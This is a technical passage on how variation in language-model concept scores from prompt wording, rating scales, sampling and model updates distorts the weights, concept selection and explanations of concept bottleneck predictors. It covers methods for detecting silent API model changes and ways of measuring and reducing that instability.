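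Changes to safety filters can also affect scores. OpenAI checks GPT-5.6's output for misuse in cybersecurity and biology, can block an answer partway through, and keeps revising the filters. A restaurant review is unlikely to trigger them, but a security report might. In Ludan and colleagues' system, a text whose answer was blocked would get the same neutral score as an ambiguous text.

### Rescoring a fixed set of texts

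The average concept score in daily use is a poor alarm, because the reviews themselves change from month to month. A better test keeps the texts fixed:

1. Choose about 100 probe reviews that resemble the real ones, including some borderline cases.
2. Score them twice when fitting the label predictor. The differences between these two runs show the ordinary noise.
3. Score them again on a schedule, such as once a month, with exactly the same prompt and settings.
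4. Look for an update if clearly more scores have changed than in the first two runs.

An update is easier to detect with more scores. A model might change 7% of its yes/no answers when the same prompts are run again, even without an update. For one concept and 100 reviews, that is about 7 changes, and 11 could easily be chance. For ten concepts there are 1,000 answers, so about 70 should change without an update. If the answers vary independently, the standard deviation is 8, and 110 changes would be strong evidence of an update.

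This test directly measures the scores that the bottleneck uses, but it takes 1,000 queries if each covers one concept, and it can miss a change that affects only reviews unlike the probes. Frequent checks also become expensive. The DailyBench project ran a set of benchmarks on five models four times a day, but stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

### Comparing two sets of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat the problem as a two-sample test. They collect answers from an API and from a trusted copy of the model, and test whether both sets could come from the same distribution. Their measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

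MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are answers from the trusted copy, y and y′ are answers from the API, and k is the number of positions where two answers have the same token. If the two models are identical, answers from different sets match as often as answers from the same set, and the result is close to 0.

For a one-word answer, k is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 otherwise. Suppose the old version says "yes" 60% of the time and the new one 80%. Two answers from the old version agree with probability 0.52, two from the new one with probability 0.68, and one from each with probability 0.56. MMD² is then 0.52 + 0.68 − 1.12 = 0.08. Shuffling the answers between the two sets many times shows how often chance alone would produce a value that large.

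With about ten answers per prompt, the test's median power, or chance of detecting a real change, was 77.4%. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints serving four Llama models and found that 11 gave different answers from Meta's released weights.

The test is much worse at detecting some changes. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), its power to detect quantization of a smaller model stayed below 0.2 and was usually close to 0.05, which is no better than chance at the usual 5% false-alarm rate. The same model could also look different when providers ran it with different software.

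Users of a closed commercial model have no trusted copy of it, so they have to compare new answers with old ones from the same API. They can't make this comparison after an update unless they saved enough answers beforehand. *DiFR* (2025) describes a rank-based uniformity test that needs only one API answer per prompt, but the test compares that answer with about 100 from a local copy of the model.

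### Tracking probabilities and near-ties

Token probabilities reveal a change with far fewer queries, because they can move slightly without changing the written answer. The method of Chauvin and colleagues sends the single letter "x", asks for one token of output and records the logarithms of the highest token probabilities. It compares ten such records from before with ten from now:

S = (1/n) Σ_i |average log-probability of token i now − average before|

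The sum covers the n tokens that appear in the records. If S exceeds nearly all the values obtained by shuffling the 20 records between the two groups, something has changed.

Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on 290 slightly altered versions of five open models. An altered model had a higher S than an unaltered one in 91.5% of comparisons. The corresponding rates were 87.8% for a test with 100 algebra questions and 67.0% for Model Equality Testing. Sending the letter once an hour costs $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $332 for the 100 questions.

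The method's main limitation is that it needs token probabilities, which only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned. It also can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, and a shift in the response to "x" doesn't show whether any concept score has moved. If a bottleneck already uses token-probability scores, its users can check for changes in those scores by running the same test on its probe reviews.

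The group's newer method doesn't need token probabilities. It looks for border inputs, prompts where the two most probable first tokens are almost exactly tied. At temperature zero, the model sometimes returns one token and sometimes the other on these prompts. A tiny change to the model tends to break the tie, and the model then returns the same token every time. This sensitivity is also a good reason to include borderline reviews among the probes.

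| Method | Queries per check | What it requires | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescoring probe texts | 1,000 for 100 texts and ten concepts | Saved scores from before | Changes on texts unlike the probes |
| Model Equality Testing | 250 (25 prompts, ten answers each) | A trusted copy or saved answers | Quantization of small models |
| Token-probability tracking | 10 | Token probabilities | Changes that don't affect the first token |
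| Border inputs | 15 (five prompts, three answers each) | Temperature zero and a visible first token | Changes that don't affect the first token |

Finding border inputs takes extra queries at the start, though fewer than 1,500 for most of the endpoints tested. The method fails if the provider hides the model's reasoning, because the first token is then hidden too. It also can't run as designed on recent Claude models or GPT-6 Astra, which don't accept a temperature of zero. For those models, rescoring probe texts is probably the most practical option. Where a cheap test is possible, it can run daily and trigger the full set of probes when it detects a change.

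### What an update does to a deployed bottleneck

The label predictor learned its weights from the old version's scores. Suppose the old version counted only complaints about a wait as slow service, and the new version counts any mention of a wait. A review that praises the food (0.9) and neutrally mentions waiting 20 minutes now gets a slow-service score of 1 instead of 0. The probability of a positive label falls from 0.91 to 0.33, and slow service replaces food as the main reason for the prediction, although the predictor's weights haven't changed.

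A model update can look like a change in the restaurants. Suppose 10% of reviews complain about the wait and another 10% mention it neutrally. If the new version counts the neutral mentions as complaints, the measured share of complaints doubles, and a manager could reasonably conclude that the service had become worse. Rescoring last month's reviews with the new version would show that the service hadn't changed.

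When a provider announces a model's retirement, both the old and new versions are available during the notice period, so the person running the bottleneck can score the same labeled reviews with each and refit the label predictor to the new scores. If the provider redirects requests to the new version without notice, the old version may already be unavailable.

Once a provider shuts down a model snapshot, users can no longer regenerate the explanations that depended on it. The weights that Ludan and colleagues learned with GPT-4-0613 still exist, but without that model nobody can produce matching scores for a new review. Saved scores let people repeat the arithmetic behind an old prediction, but not check the scores themselves. For example, if someone appeals the removal of a post after the moderation system's scoring model has shut down, nobody can check whether a slightly different wording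 of the concept question would have kept the post online.

OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date. Claude models could remain available longer on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, which set their own retirement dates. Anthropic acknowledges that retirements cut researchers off from models they need for comparisons. It has committed to preserving their weights and hopes to make past models available again, but gives no date.

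### Keeping a copy of the model

Users who download a model's open weights and run it themselves avoid both redirects and retirements. Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues used Llama models and McInerney and colleagues used Flan-T5-XXL, so anyone with the same files can still test those models with the same questions.

Renting an open model from a hosting company doesn't give the same protection. The hourly monitoring found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, and the redirected Mistral model was also open-weight.

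A local copy doesn't remove variation from hardware and server software. Scores can also depend on the tokenizer, which converts between text and tokens, as well as on the weights. On one endpoint in the hourly monitoring, the probabilities stayed the same but the text of the tokens changed, probably because the provider had altered the tokenizer. A scoring program that looks for the exact token "yes" could fail after such a change, even though the model is identical.

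## What unstable scores do to weights and explanations

Changes in wording, scale, sampling, hardware and model version all affect the label predictor by changing the score it receives for the same text. The consequences depend on whether the weights stay frozen or are refitted, and on whether the change is the same for every text.

With frozen weights w, an error ε in each concept score changes the logit by

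change in logit = Σ_k w_k × ε_k

In the restaurant example, an error of 0.1 in the food score moves the logit by 0.2, and an error of 0.1 in the slow-service score moves it by 0.3. Errors in several concepts can cancel or add up. Suppose both scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the errors are independent, the logit's standard deviation is √(0.2² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.36. If a halo effect drives both errors, so that a good impression raises the food score and lowers the slow-service score by the same amount, the standard deviation is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5.

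Zhang, Barry and Brandao (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability*, tested frozen predictors on images with noisy concept scores. For each test image, they picked up to 50% of the concepts and moved each chosen score to a random value on the other side of 0.5. As the noise increased, logistic regression lost accuracy on all three datasets. It lost more than an alternative predictor that compares the scores with an ideal list of present and absent concepts for each class. This may be because logistic regression can put a large weight on one noisy concept, whereas the alternative gives every concept equal influence. But the alternative also needed slightly more manual corrections to fix a wrong prediction, since its lower sensitivity to errors also makes it less sensitive to corrections.

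Moving a score across 0.5 is a more severe change than most of the scale shifts described earlier, which averaged about 0.1. Zhang and colleagues also report only accuracy, so their test doesn't show how the explanations changed.

### What refitting can absorb

Suppose a new rating scale turns every score s into a + b × s. If someone refits the predictor without a penalty, it can make exactly the same predictions as before:

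new weight = w / b

new intercept = old intercept − w × a / b

The signed scale that gives absent concepts a score of 0.5 has a = 0.5 and b = 0.5. Refitting changes the slow-service weight from −3 to −6 and the intercept from 0.5 to 3.5. A review that praises the food (0.9) and doesn't mention the wait still gets a logit of 2.3, but its explanation now lists a slow-service contribution of −6 × 0.5 = −3, the largest in magnitude of any concept. Measuring contributions relative to the average score avoids this problem, because w × (score − average score) is the same on both scales.

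Many label predictors are fitted with a penalty on large weights. McInerney and colleagues, for example, used their software's default, which adds λ times the sum of the squared weights to the quantity being minimized. If the range of a concept's scores halves, its weight must double to keep the same predictions. Doubling the weight would quadruple its penalty, so the fitted weight less than doubles. In a linear regression with one concept, halving the range changes the predictions in the same way as quadrupling λ. Rescaling every concept's scores to the same standard deviation before fitting removes this dependence on scale.

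Refitting can't undo a nonlinear change in the scores. Suppose a new wording lowers the score for moderate complaints from 0.5 to 0.25 but leaves 0 and 1 unchanged. The old scores contributed 0, −1.5 and −3 to the logit, and no linear function of the new scores gives all three values. With equal numbers of reviews at each score, the best-fitting line gives −0.35, −1.04 and −3.12. The refitted predictor would therefore rate reviews with no complaint too low and those with a moderate complaint too high.

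### How random noise moves the weights

Random noise is different again, because it changes each text's score by a different amount. Its effect on an ordinary linear regression depends on the reliability r, the share of the variance in a score that comes from real differences between texts:

r = Var(true score) / (Var(true score) + Var(noise))

With a single concept, the fitted weight is the covariance between the observed score and the outcome, divided by the variance of the observed score. Independent noise doesn't change the covariance, on average, but it increases the variance, so

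fitted weight = true weight × r

The single sampled rating in an earlier section had a noise standard deviation of 0.24. If every review's rating were that noisy, and the true slow-service scores had a standard deviation of 0.35, r would be 0.68 and a weight of −3 would shrink to about −2.0. Averaging ten samples per review would raise r to 0.95 and bring the weight back to about −2.9.

A second concept complicates matters. Let two concepts have true scores x₁ and x₂, each with a variance of 1 and with a correlation of c. The outcome is b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ plus unrelated variation. Only the first score is noisy, so its observed variance is 1/r. Least squares chooses weights w₁ and w₂ that satisfy

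w₁ / r + c × w₂ = b₁ + c × b₂

c × w₁ + w₂ = c × b₁ + b₂

Each equation makes the prediction's covariance with one concept equal to the outcome's covariance with it. The solution is

w₁ = b₁ × r(1 − c²) / (1 − r × c²)

w₂ = b₂ + b₁ × c(1 − r) / (1 − r × c²)

When one of two correlated concepts has noisy scores, it loses weight and the other gains some of that weight. Suppose slow service affects the outcome (b₁ = 1) and a crowded room doesn't (b₂ = 0), but crowded restaurants tend to be slow (c = 0.6). If the slow service scores have a reliability of 0.8, the regression weights are 0.72 for slow service and 0.17 for crowding. Crowding gets a weight because its stable scores help estimate how slow the service really was.

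| Correlation between the concepts | Reliability of the first | Weight of the relevant concept | Weight of the irrelevant concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.78 | 0.06 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.43 | 0.51 |

In the last row, the irrelevant concept has the larger weight. Noise can also reverse a weight's sign. With c = 0.6 and r = 0.8, a true weight of −0.1 for crowding would become +0.07.

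These weights don't accurately describe what affects the outcome, but they are the best linear weights for predicting it from scores this noisy. If the scores become more reliable after training, the weights therefore need refitting. A predictor that uses averages of ten samples but keeps weights learned from single ratings will give too little weight to the scores that have become more reliable.

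The formulas hold only approximately for logistic label predictors, and they work best when the weights and the noise are small. They also assume that the noise is independent of the true score, which can't be the case for yes/no concepts, where an error can only lower a 1 or raise a 0. For a single yes/no concept in a linear regression, the equivalent of r is

(share of "yes" scores that are right) + (share of "no" scores that are right) − 1

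This factor depends heavily on how common the concept is. If the scoring model mislabels 5% of the reviews that complain about the wait and 5% of those that don't, its accuracy is 95% however common complaints are. The factor is 0.90 when half of all reviews complain. When only 5% do, half of the "yes" scores are false alarms and the factor falls to 0.50, which halves the weight.

### Errors that are related to the label

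So far, the errors have had nothing to do with the outcome. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, give a more general result for a regression that uses a language model's labels as predictors. For one concept it is

fitted weight = (A × true weight) + B

Here A is the slope from regressing the true score on the observed score, which equals r for independent noise. B is the slope from regressing the part of the outcome that the true score doesn't explain on the observed score. Independent noise makes B zero, but if the errors correlate with that unexplained part, B can raise or lower the weight. Average accuracy, however high, doesn't measure B.

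Graded scores can easily pick up such a relationship. Suppose neither of two reviews mentions the service, but the scoring model gives slow service 0.05 in the enthusiastic one and 0.15 in the sour one. At a weight of −3, this difference moves the logit by 0.3. Researchers call this leakage, because information about the label reaches the predictor through a concept that shouldn't contain it. Feng and colleagues note that the risk is greatest when a system trains the concept scorer and the label predictor together. A prompted model isn't trained this way, but it still reads the whole review and can react to its tone. Leakage can make a bottleneck more accurate, so a prompt that removes it may improve the concept scores but lower accuracy.

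The way a program handles long texts can have a similar effect. McInerney and colleagues split each clinical note into as many as four chunks and kept the highest score for each concept. If the model wrongly answers "yes" for 5% of chunks and the errors are independent, the chance of a false "yes" rises from 5% for a one-chunk note to 19% for a four-chunk note. If sicker patients have longer notes, these false answers will be more common among patients who later return to the hospital, and every concept could gain some weight for that reason alone.

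*Inference for Regression with Variables Generated by AI or Machine Learning* (Battaglia, Christensen and colleagues, 2024) shows in theory and in several applications that treating such variables as ordinary data biases the regression weights and makes the usual confidence intervals invalid. Collecting more texts narrows the intervals around the wrong value without removing the bias.

### Evidence on weights

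No published study seems to have varied the prompt, rating scale or scoring model of a text bottleneck and reported the effect on its weights, selected concepts or explanations. The closest evidence comes from a regression on news headlines, image bottlenecks with artificial noise, and one text bottleneck whose weights can be compared with a reference.

Ludwig and colleagues asked five GPT models whether financial headlines from 2019 were positive, negative or neutral for the company concerned. They used nine prompts, which differed in answer format, persona and instructions such as "think carefully". They then used each set of labels to predict stock returns. For returns over ten days, the weight on a positive headline was −1.58 at the 5th percentile of the model and prompt combinations and 1.19 at the 95th. The average ten-day return was 0.59 in the same units.

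This regression is unusually prone to sign changes because it also included the model's rating of how big the news was and the interaction of that rating with the label. The reported weight therefore describes a positive headline of zero magnitude, which is very rare in the data, and estimates for such extreme cases are usually unstable. The range of weights also combines differences between models with differences between prompts. It is good evidence that someone who interprets a single weight can reach opposite conclusions, but it doesn't show that the predicted returns changed as much.

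Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, added noise during training instead. They reversed a random share of the concept labels in two image datasets, trained a network to predict the concepts from these labels, and fitted a linear label predictor. On a dataset of 200 bird species, the results were:

| Reversed concept labels | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy | Species accuracy after correcting every concept by hand |
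|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.5% | 74.3% | 99.8% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.4% | 95.7% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 53.1% |

Correcting scores by hand doesn't repair weights that the predictor learned from bad scores, so with 40% noise, species accuracy was only 53.1% even when every concept was right (last column).

Park and colleagues also traced the five most important concepts for one species, Le Conte's sparrow. With 20% noise, their order stayed largely the same. With 40%, they lost much of their weight and irrelevant concepts gained large weights, in line with the formulas above. However, the predictor was right only 4% of the time at that level, so nobody would use it. The result for 20% noise is more informative. It shows that weights can look normal when the scores are unsound, because the ranking looked normal although species accuracy had already fallen by a third.

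The concepts that most influenced the predictor tended to lose more accuracy than average from the noise. About 23% of all concepts had above-average losses, and for 189 of the 200 species, this group included all five of the most influential concepts. Birds are a demanding test because telling 200 similar species apart takes many correct concepts at once. On a second dataset, of animals, 20% noise lowered accuracy only from 86.5% to 82.3%. A restaurant bottleneck with two labels would probably lose less accuracy too. *Concept Bottleneck Models (2020)*, the paper that introduced the design, suggested that bottlenecks are particularly effective when the concepts are less noisy than the label.

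### The same accuracy with a different explanation

When concepts overlap, weights can change with little effect on accuracy. Take two concepts with equal variance and a correlation of 0.9. One predictor puts a weight of 1 on the first concept and 0 on the second, while another puts 0.5 on each. Their logits have a correlation of 0.97, so they will usually predict the same label. But the second concept appears only in the second predictor's explanations, where it has the same weight as the first concept.

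For their clinical bottleneck, McInerney and colleagues fitted one predictor of hospital readmission to Flan-T5's concept scores and another to the hospital's diagnosis codes for the same conditions. The two predicted readmission about equally well, but coronary atherosclerosis, a narrowing of the heart's arteries, was among the most important concepts only in the predictor that used Flan-T5's scores. They found this clinically implausible and suspected scoring errors. The diagnosis codes are also noisy, so Flan-T5's errors may not explain the whole difference.

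They also asked a radiologist which concepts should matter for each of 12 findings in chest X-ray reports, and compared the answers with the learned weights. Agreement averaged 0.67 and ranged from 0.29 to 1.00 across findings, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The paper calls this good alignment, which seems generous for an average of 0.67.

When McInerney and colleagues replaced yes probabilities with plain yes/no scores, the chance that the predictions ranked a positive case above a negative one fell by 2.3 to 8.8 percentage points, depending on the task. They don't compare the weights under the two kinds of score, although they had everything needed to do so.

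### Small changes, different concept lists

Many bottlenecks choose a few concepts from a longer list, so a small change in the scores can remove a concept from the explanation altogether. A common method is the lasso, which adds a penalty on the absolute size of the weights:

quantity to minimize = prediction error + λ × Σ_k |w_k|

A large lasso penalty λ sets every weight to zero. As λ falls in a linear regression with standardized scores, the concept most strongly correlated with the label is the first to get a nonzero weight. Suppose the absolute correlations are 0.50 for slow service and 0.49 for a crowded room. If λ is large enough that only one weight is nonzero, the lasso selects slow service. Noise multiplies a concept's correlation with the label by √r, where r is the reliability of its scores. A reliability of 0.95 for slow service therefore lowers its correlation from 0.50 to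 0.487, and the lasso selects the crowded room instead.

The two bottlenecks would be almost equally accurate. But a restaurant manager who sees slow service on the list might hire more waiters, while one who sees crowding might take fewer bookings.

Language models make such near-ties more likely, because they can propose endless variations on a concept. Feng and colleagues give the example of smoking status, which overlaps with whether a patient has quit smoking and with substance use in general. In the simplest version of the accept-or-reject rule in their method, BC-LLM, the probability of accepting a new concept is

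min(1, likelihood with the new concept / likelihood with the old one)

where both likelihoods come from held-out data. With 400 held-out texts, tiny differences accumulate. Suppose the new concept would fit exactly as well as the old one if the scores were stable, but noise lowers its log-likelihood by 0.005 per text. The ratio is then e^(−400 × 0.005) = 0.14, so the chance of acceptance falls from 100% to 14%. A different decision here also changes which concepts the language model proposes later.

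BC-LLM reduces the problem by keeping many concept lists and combining their predictions. A user can then see that slow service appears in, say, 60% of the lists and crowding in 35%. These percentages show uncertainty that a single list would hide, but all the lists depend on the same scoring model and style of prompt, so the percentages don't include the uncertainty about what another wording would have produced.

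### Conclusions from language-model labels

People also use bottleneck weights to draw conclusions about the world, such as what makes diners unhappy. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often language-model labels lead to wrong conclusions in social science. They collected 13 million labels from 18 models for 37 annotation tasks, with at least five prompts per task. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether one party's manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than another's, and compared the results with those from human labels.

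With GPT-4o's labels, the tests found a significant difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show a difference, the tests missed it in 32% of cases and found the opposite in 4%. Baumann and colleagues average the error rates for the two kinds of case, which gives 31% overall. For the smallest models the overall rate was 50%, close to the 53% for labels chosen at random. When a test found a real difference in the right direction, its estimated size was still off by at least 41% on average for every model.

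These percentages don't apply directly to a bottleneck. In these regressions the language model's label is the outcome, whereas in a bottleneck its scores are the predictors. A result also counts as wrong if it merely crosses the threshold for statistical significance, and a label predictor has no such threshold for its weights. Error rates were highest near the threshold but remained substantial far from it.

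Labels chosen at random produced false differences in only 8% of cases, far fewer than GPT-4o's labels did. For several tasks and models, conclusions were also less reliable than they would have been with random errors at the same accuracy. This suggests that language models' errors often differ systematically between groups of texts. If the same is true of concept scores, the formulas for random noise understate the problem, because they leave out the B in Ludwig and colleagues' result.

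Baumann and colleagues report that prompt choices account for less than 1% of the explained variation in errors. This figure may understate the effect of prompts, because the analysis compared only broad types of prompt, such as short or detailed, and controlled for the accuracy of the labels. If a prompt caused errors by making the labels less accurate, the analysis would attribute those errors to accuracy. The analysis also explained only 15% of the total variation. When the researchers looked for the most misleading combination of model and prompt, they could produce a false difference for 94% of the hypotheses where no real difference existed. Such a high figure isn't surprising with at least 90 combinations to choose from, but someone who tries many prompts and keeps the most appealing weights runs the same risk.

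*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* gives a more favorable view of the models. Thirteen language models and three human coders labeled texts from 14 political science studies, and the models disagreed with one another mostly on texts where the humans also disagreed. Such texts may have no true score, so a weight that depends on how the model scores them reflects the concept's unsettled definition as much as the model's unreliability. The three coders were the paper's authors, though 165 crowd workers also labeled the texts.

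Ambiguous texts probably don't explain all the wrong conclusions that Baumann and colleagues found, because the errors remained common after they removed texts on which human annotators disagreed. But many of their tasks had only one annotator per text, so some ambiguous texts must have stayed in.

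## Measuring the instability and reducing it

Someone building a bottleneck can measure these effects on their own concepts with one experiment. The results show whether it is worth using several wordings, collecting human labels or replacing the prompted model.

### A crossed experiment

A crossed design scores every text under every combination of conditions, which makes it possible to separate one influence from another. For slow service, it might include:

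- 100 reviews like those that the bottleneck will score
- four paraphrases of the question, after a person has checked that they keep the meaning
- two scales, such as 0 to 5 and 0 to 9 (single digits avoid the problem with "10")
- two readouts, the written rating and the expected value
- three runs of each prompt
- two model versions

Both readouts can come from the same call if the service returns token probabilities and the model answers without reasoning first. The experiment then takes 100 × 4 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 4,800 calls per concept. For ten concepts this is 48,000 calls, six times as many as it takes to score 800 reviews once. A smaller version with 50 reviews and two runs takes 1,600 calls per concept. The concepts with the largest weights are a sensible place to start, because their errors change the predictions most.

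### Splitting the variance

Take one scale, readout and version first. Each score is then a sum of five parts:

score = overall average + text + wording + (text × wording) + run

The wording part is a shift that affects every review's score equally. The text × wording part covers reviews whose scores change differently under a paraphrase, such as one that mentions a wait without complaining. The run part is the variation in scores when the same prompt runs again.

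An analysis of variance gives a mean square (MS) for each part, which is a sum of squared deviations divided by its degrees of freedom. With N texts, P wordings and S runs, the variances are:

run = MS_run

text × wording = (MS_text×wording − MS_run) / S

wording = (MS_wording − MS_text×wording) / (N × S)

text = (MS_text − MS_text×wording) / (P × S)

Suppose the 100 reviews, four wordings and three runs give mean squares of 0.506 for text, 0.626 for wording, 0.026 for text × wording and 0.002 for run. The variances are then 0.04 for text, 0.002 for wording, 0.008 for text × wording and 0.002 for run. The variances for wording and text × wording add up to 0.01, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

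These numbers are invented, but the run variance is realistic. When Camuffo and colleagues repeated one prompt 100 times, GPT-4o's probability for business A ranged from 0.68 to 0.92. If the probabilities are normally distributed, a range that wide suggests a variance of about 0.002.

The reliability of an average over P wordings with S calls each is

reliability = text / (text + wording / P + run / (P × S))

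where "wording" now means the combined 0.01. For a single call it is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.01 + 0.002) = 0.77. The table adds the number of calls needed to score 800 reviews on ten concepts, one concept at a time.

| Wordings | Calls per wording | Reliability | Calls for 800 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.77 | 8,000 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.79 | 32,000 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.93 | 32,000 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.92 | 240,000 |
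| 10 | 1 | 0.97 | 80,000 |

Using a new wording for each call reduces both the wording variance and the run variance, while repeating one wording reduces only the run variance, which was already small. If the paraphrases are sound, new wordings therefore always do at least as well for the same money. The extra cost continues after training, since every new review needs the same number of calls.

If the bottleneck uses the same wording throughout, its intercept absorbs the shift that the wording causes equally in all reviews' scores. This removes 0.002 from the error and raises the reliability of a single call from 0.77 to 0.80. The text × wording variance of 0.008 remains. Fixing the wording makes that part of the score repeatable, but an equally good question would still rank some reviews differently.

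Nobody would normally average over the scale, readout or version, so for these it is more useful to report the difference between the two conditions for each text, after averaging over wordings and runs. Half the squared difference is a variance that can be compared with the others. For example, an average shift of 0.1 between two scales corresponds to a variance of 0.005.

Four wordings give only a rough estimate of the shift between wordings. If the shifts follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the expected mean square runs from about a third to 14 times the observed value. The estimate of the text × wording variance is much more precise because it uses all 100 reviews.

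Measured reliability also depends on the choice of texts. It compares the noise with the differences between texts, so a sample of furious and delighted reviews would make almost any prompt look reliable. When the texts don't differ, reliability looks low. Camuffo and colleagues had six models judge the same pair of businesses 20 times each. The models agreed 58.7% of the time, but Cohen's κ, which measures agreement beyond chance, averaged 0.026. With a single pair, there were no differences between items for the models to agree about, so the low κ is weak evidence of how they would perform on varied texts.

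For ratings with a few ordered levels, *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* instead gives each version of the prompt its own thresholds between ratings but assumes that each text has one underlying strength. This can show, for example, that a paraphrase makes the model less likely to give a 5 but doesn't change the threshold between 1 and 2.

### A decomposition with seven models

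*Same Text, Different Numbers* (Boustanifar and Mansouri, 2026) applies this kind of analysis to models instead of wordings. Seven models from different companies scored the question-and-answer part of 1,946 earnings calls on 13 measures, with identical prompts at temperature zero. On average, differences between transcripts accounted for 34.4% of the variance, and differences between the models' overall levels for 33.4%. The remaining 32.2% came from differences between models that varied by transcript. This share also includes any variation between runs, which can't be separated out because each model scored each transcript only once.

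Transcripts accounted for 74% of the variance in sentiment but only 4% in a "specificity ratio", the number of specific words divided by all words. The ratio had the most explicit rule of the 13 measures, but the models were bad at counting, and their word totals ranged from a tenth of the true number to more than double. Using the true totals raised the average rank correlation between models from 0.23 to 0.47. If a concept involves counting or arithmetic, ordinary code should do that part.

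The average shares imply a reliability of 0.344 for one model's score. If only the ranking of texts matters, differences in level between models don't count, and the reliability is 34.4 / (34.4 + 32.2) = 0.52. Averaging the scores of seven models raises these reliabilities to 0.79 and 0.88. In the paper's results by measure, the seven-model average reached a reliability of 0.80 for rankings on ten of the 13 measures, but for score levels on only five. A label predictor trained on scores from one set of models therefore can't safely use scores from another set, even if both sets rank the texts similarly.

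The models also reported their confidence, but this didn't help identify which texts need more calls. When both models in a pair were at least as confident as usual, their average correlation fell from 0.52 to 0.48.

Prompt wording can explain little variance compared with other sources. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) found this when it compared a basic prompt, one that asked for reasoning and one that imitated document retrieval. Scores can still be unreliable when raters differ little. In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025), AI raters varied less than human raters overall but ranked the writers less consistently, which made their scores less reliable. The text × wording variance is therefore worth checking even when the average scores barely change.

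### How much averaging over prompts helps

In *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, Liu (2026) wrote 20 equivalent prompts for sorting 500 questions by the type of answer they call for. At temperature zero, GPT-4o mini's accuracy ranged from 54.6% to 80.8% depending on the prompt, and Llama 3.1 8B's from 39.2% to 75.6%. A majority vote over ten prompts raised average accuracy by about 9% and cut the standard deviation of the agreement between labelings by 90%. The 90% figure is probably too favorable. Two random groups of ten from the same 20 prompts share five on average, so their votes would agree partly because they contain the same labels.

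*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) combined an original grading prompt with four paraphrases. The table shows the correlation with human scores on three datasets: dialogue replies, chatbot answers, and pairs of texts compared for content.

| Dataset | Original prompt | Majority vote | Average | Majority, only where over half agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UPHELD (content) | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
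| Topical-Chat (dialogue) | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| LLM-Arena (chatbots) | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

Subasic and colleagues favor the rule in the last column. But that rule gives no score when the prompts disagree too much, and on tasks with more than two possible scores, over half of the prompts agreed in only 58.7% of cases. A bottleneck needs a score for every review, so the plain average is the better choice. It also beat the majority vote on all three datasets.

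The average raised the correlation by 10% to 29% over the original prompt. In the worked example, using four wordings instead of one would raise the correlation with an error-free score by 10%, since √(0.93 / 0.77) = 1.10. The measured gains are therefore plausible for prompts at least as unstable as those in the example.

Subasic and colleagues didn't compare five wordings with five calls to the same wording, so some of the gain may come from asking repeatedly. Repetition probably doesn't explain much of the gain, because they ran the models at a temperature close to zero, where repeated calls gave the same score 89.8% of the time. Repeated calls agreed much less at a temperature of 0.7, so averaging them might have helped more there.

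To save money, they trained a small classifier to predict when the first answer would match the consensus, so that the program could skip the other prompts. They estimate that this cuts the average number of calls from five to two. However, they calculated this by applying 69%, the share of stable cases that skip the extra calls, to all cases. Only 44% of first answers matched the consensus on tasks with more than two scores, so the paper's figures imply about three calls. The classifier also needed nearly 370,000 training examples, which makes it impractical for a bottleneck with 800 reviews.

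### The January 2026 protocol

Camuffo and colleagues turn this approach into a protocol that specifies how many paraphrases, samples per paraphrase and model families to use. For a single label, they suggest at least three paraphrases and ten samples of each from one model, or 30 calls per text. They recommend three to five paraphrases, 20 samples of each and two models, or 120 to 200 calls. When one prompt collects several scores, the minimum is 15 calls and the recommended number is 60 to 150.

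In the worked example, the minimum budget of 30 calls gives a reliability of 0.92, while one call for each of the three paraphrases gives 0.91. Most of the samples measure the variation between runs and hardly improve the score's reliability. Once the rules for combining scores are fixed, the protocol permits a single draw per prompt at temperature zero for the final scores, but some newer models don't accept that temperature setting. Camuffo and colleagues leave the best division between paraphrases, samples and models to future research. A sensible approach is to use many samples in a pilot and then use the main budget to test different wordings.

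The protocol includes several quick tests, which translate easily to restaurant reviews:

- Swap the order of the answer options and count the changed answers.
- Remove names that have nothing to do with the concept. In Camuffo and colleagues' test, a line saying that Peter Thiel backed a business moved the result by about 13 points more than the same line with an unknown name.
- Move the relevant sentence to the middle of a long text.
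- Compare a neutral prompt with one that assigns a role.
- Count the answers that the program can't parse.

If κ between prompts or models falls below 0.4, Camuffo and colleagues recommend sending the texts to human reviewers or redesigning the question.

To catch model updates, they recommend a fixed audit set of about 100 texts, much like the probe reviews in the section on updates. In their version, 60% of the texts are clear cases, 30% are near a boundary and 10% are unusual. A change in κ of less than 0.05 passes, and a change of 0.10 or more means stopping to investigate. For yes/no labels, they consider 30 to 50 texts enough to detect a change of 0.05, which seems too optimistic:

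κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

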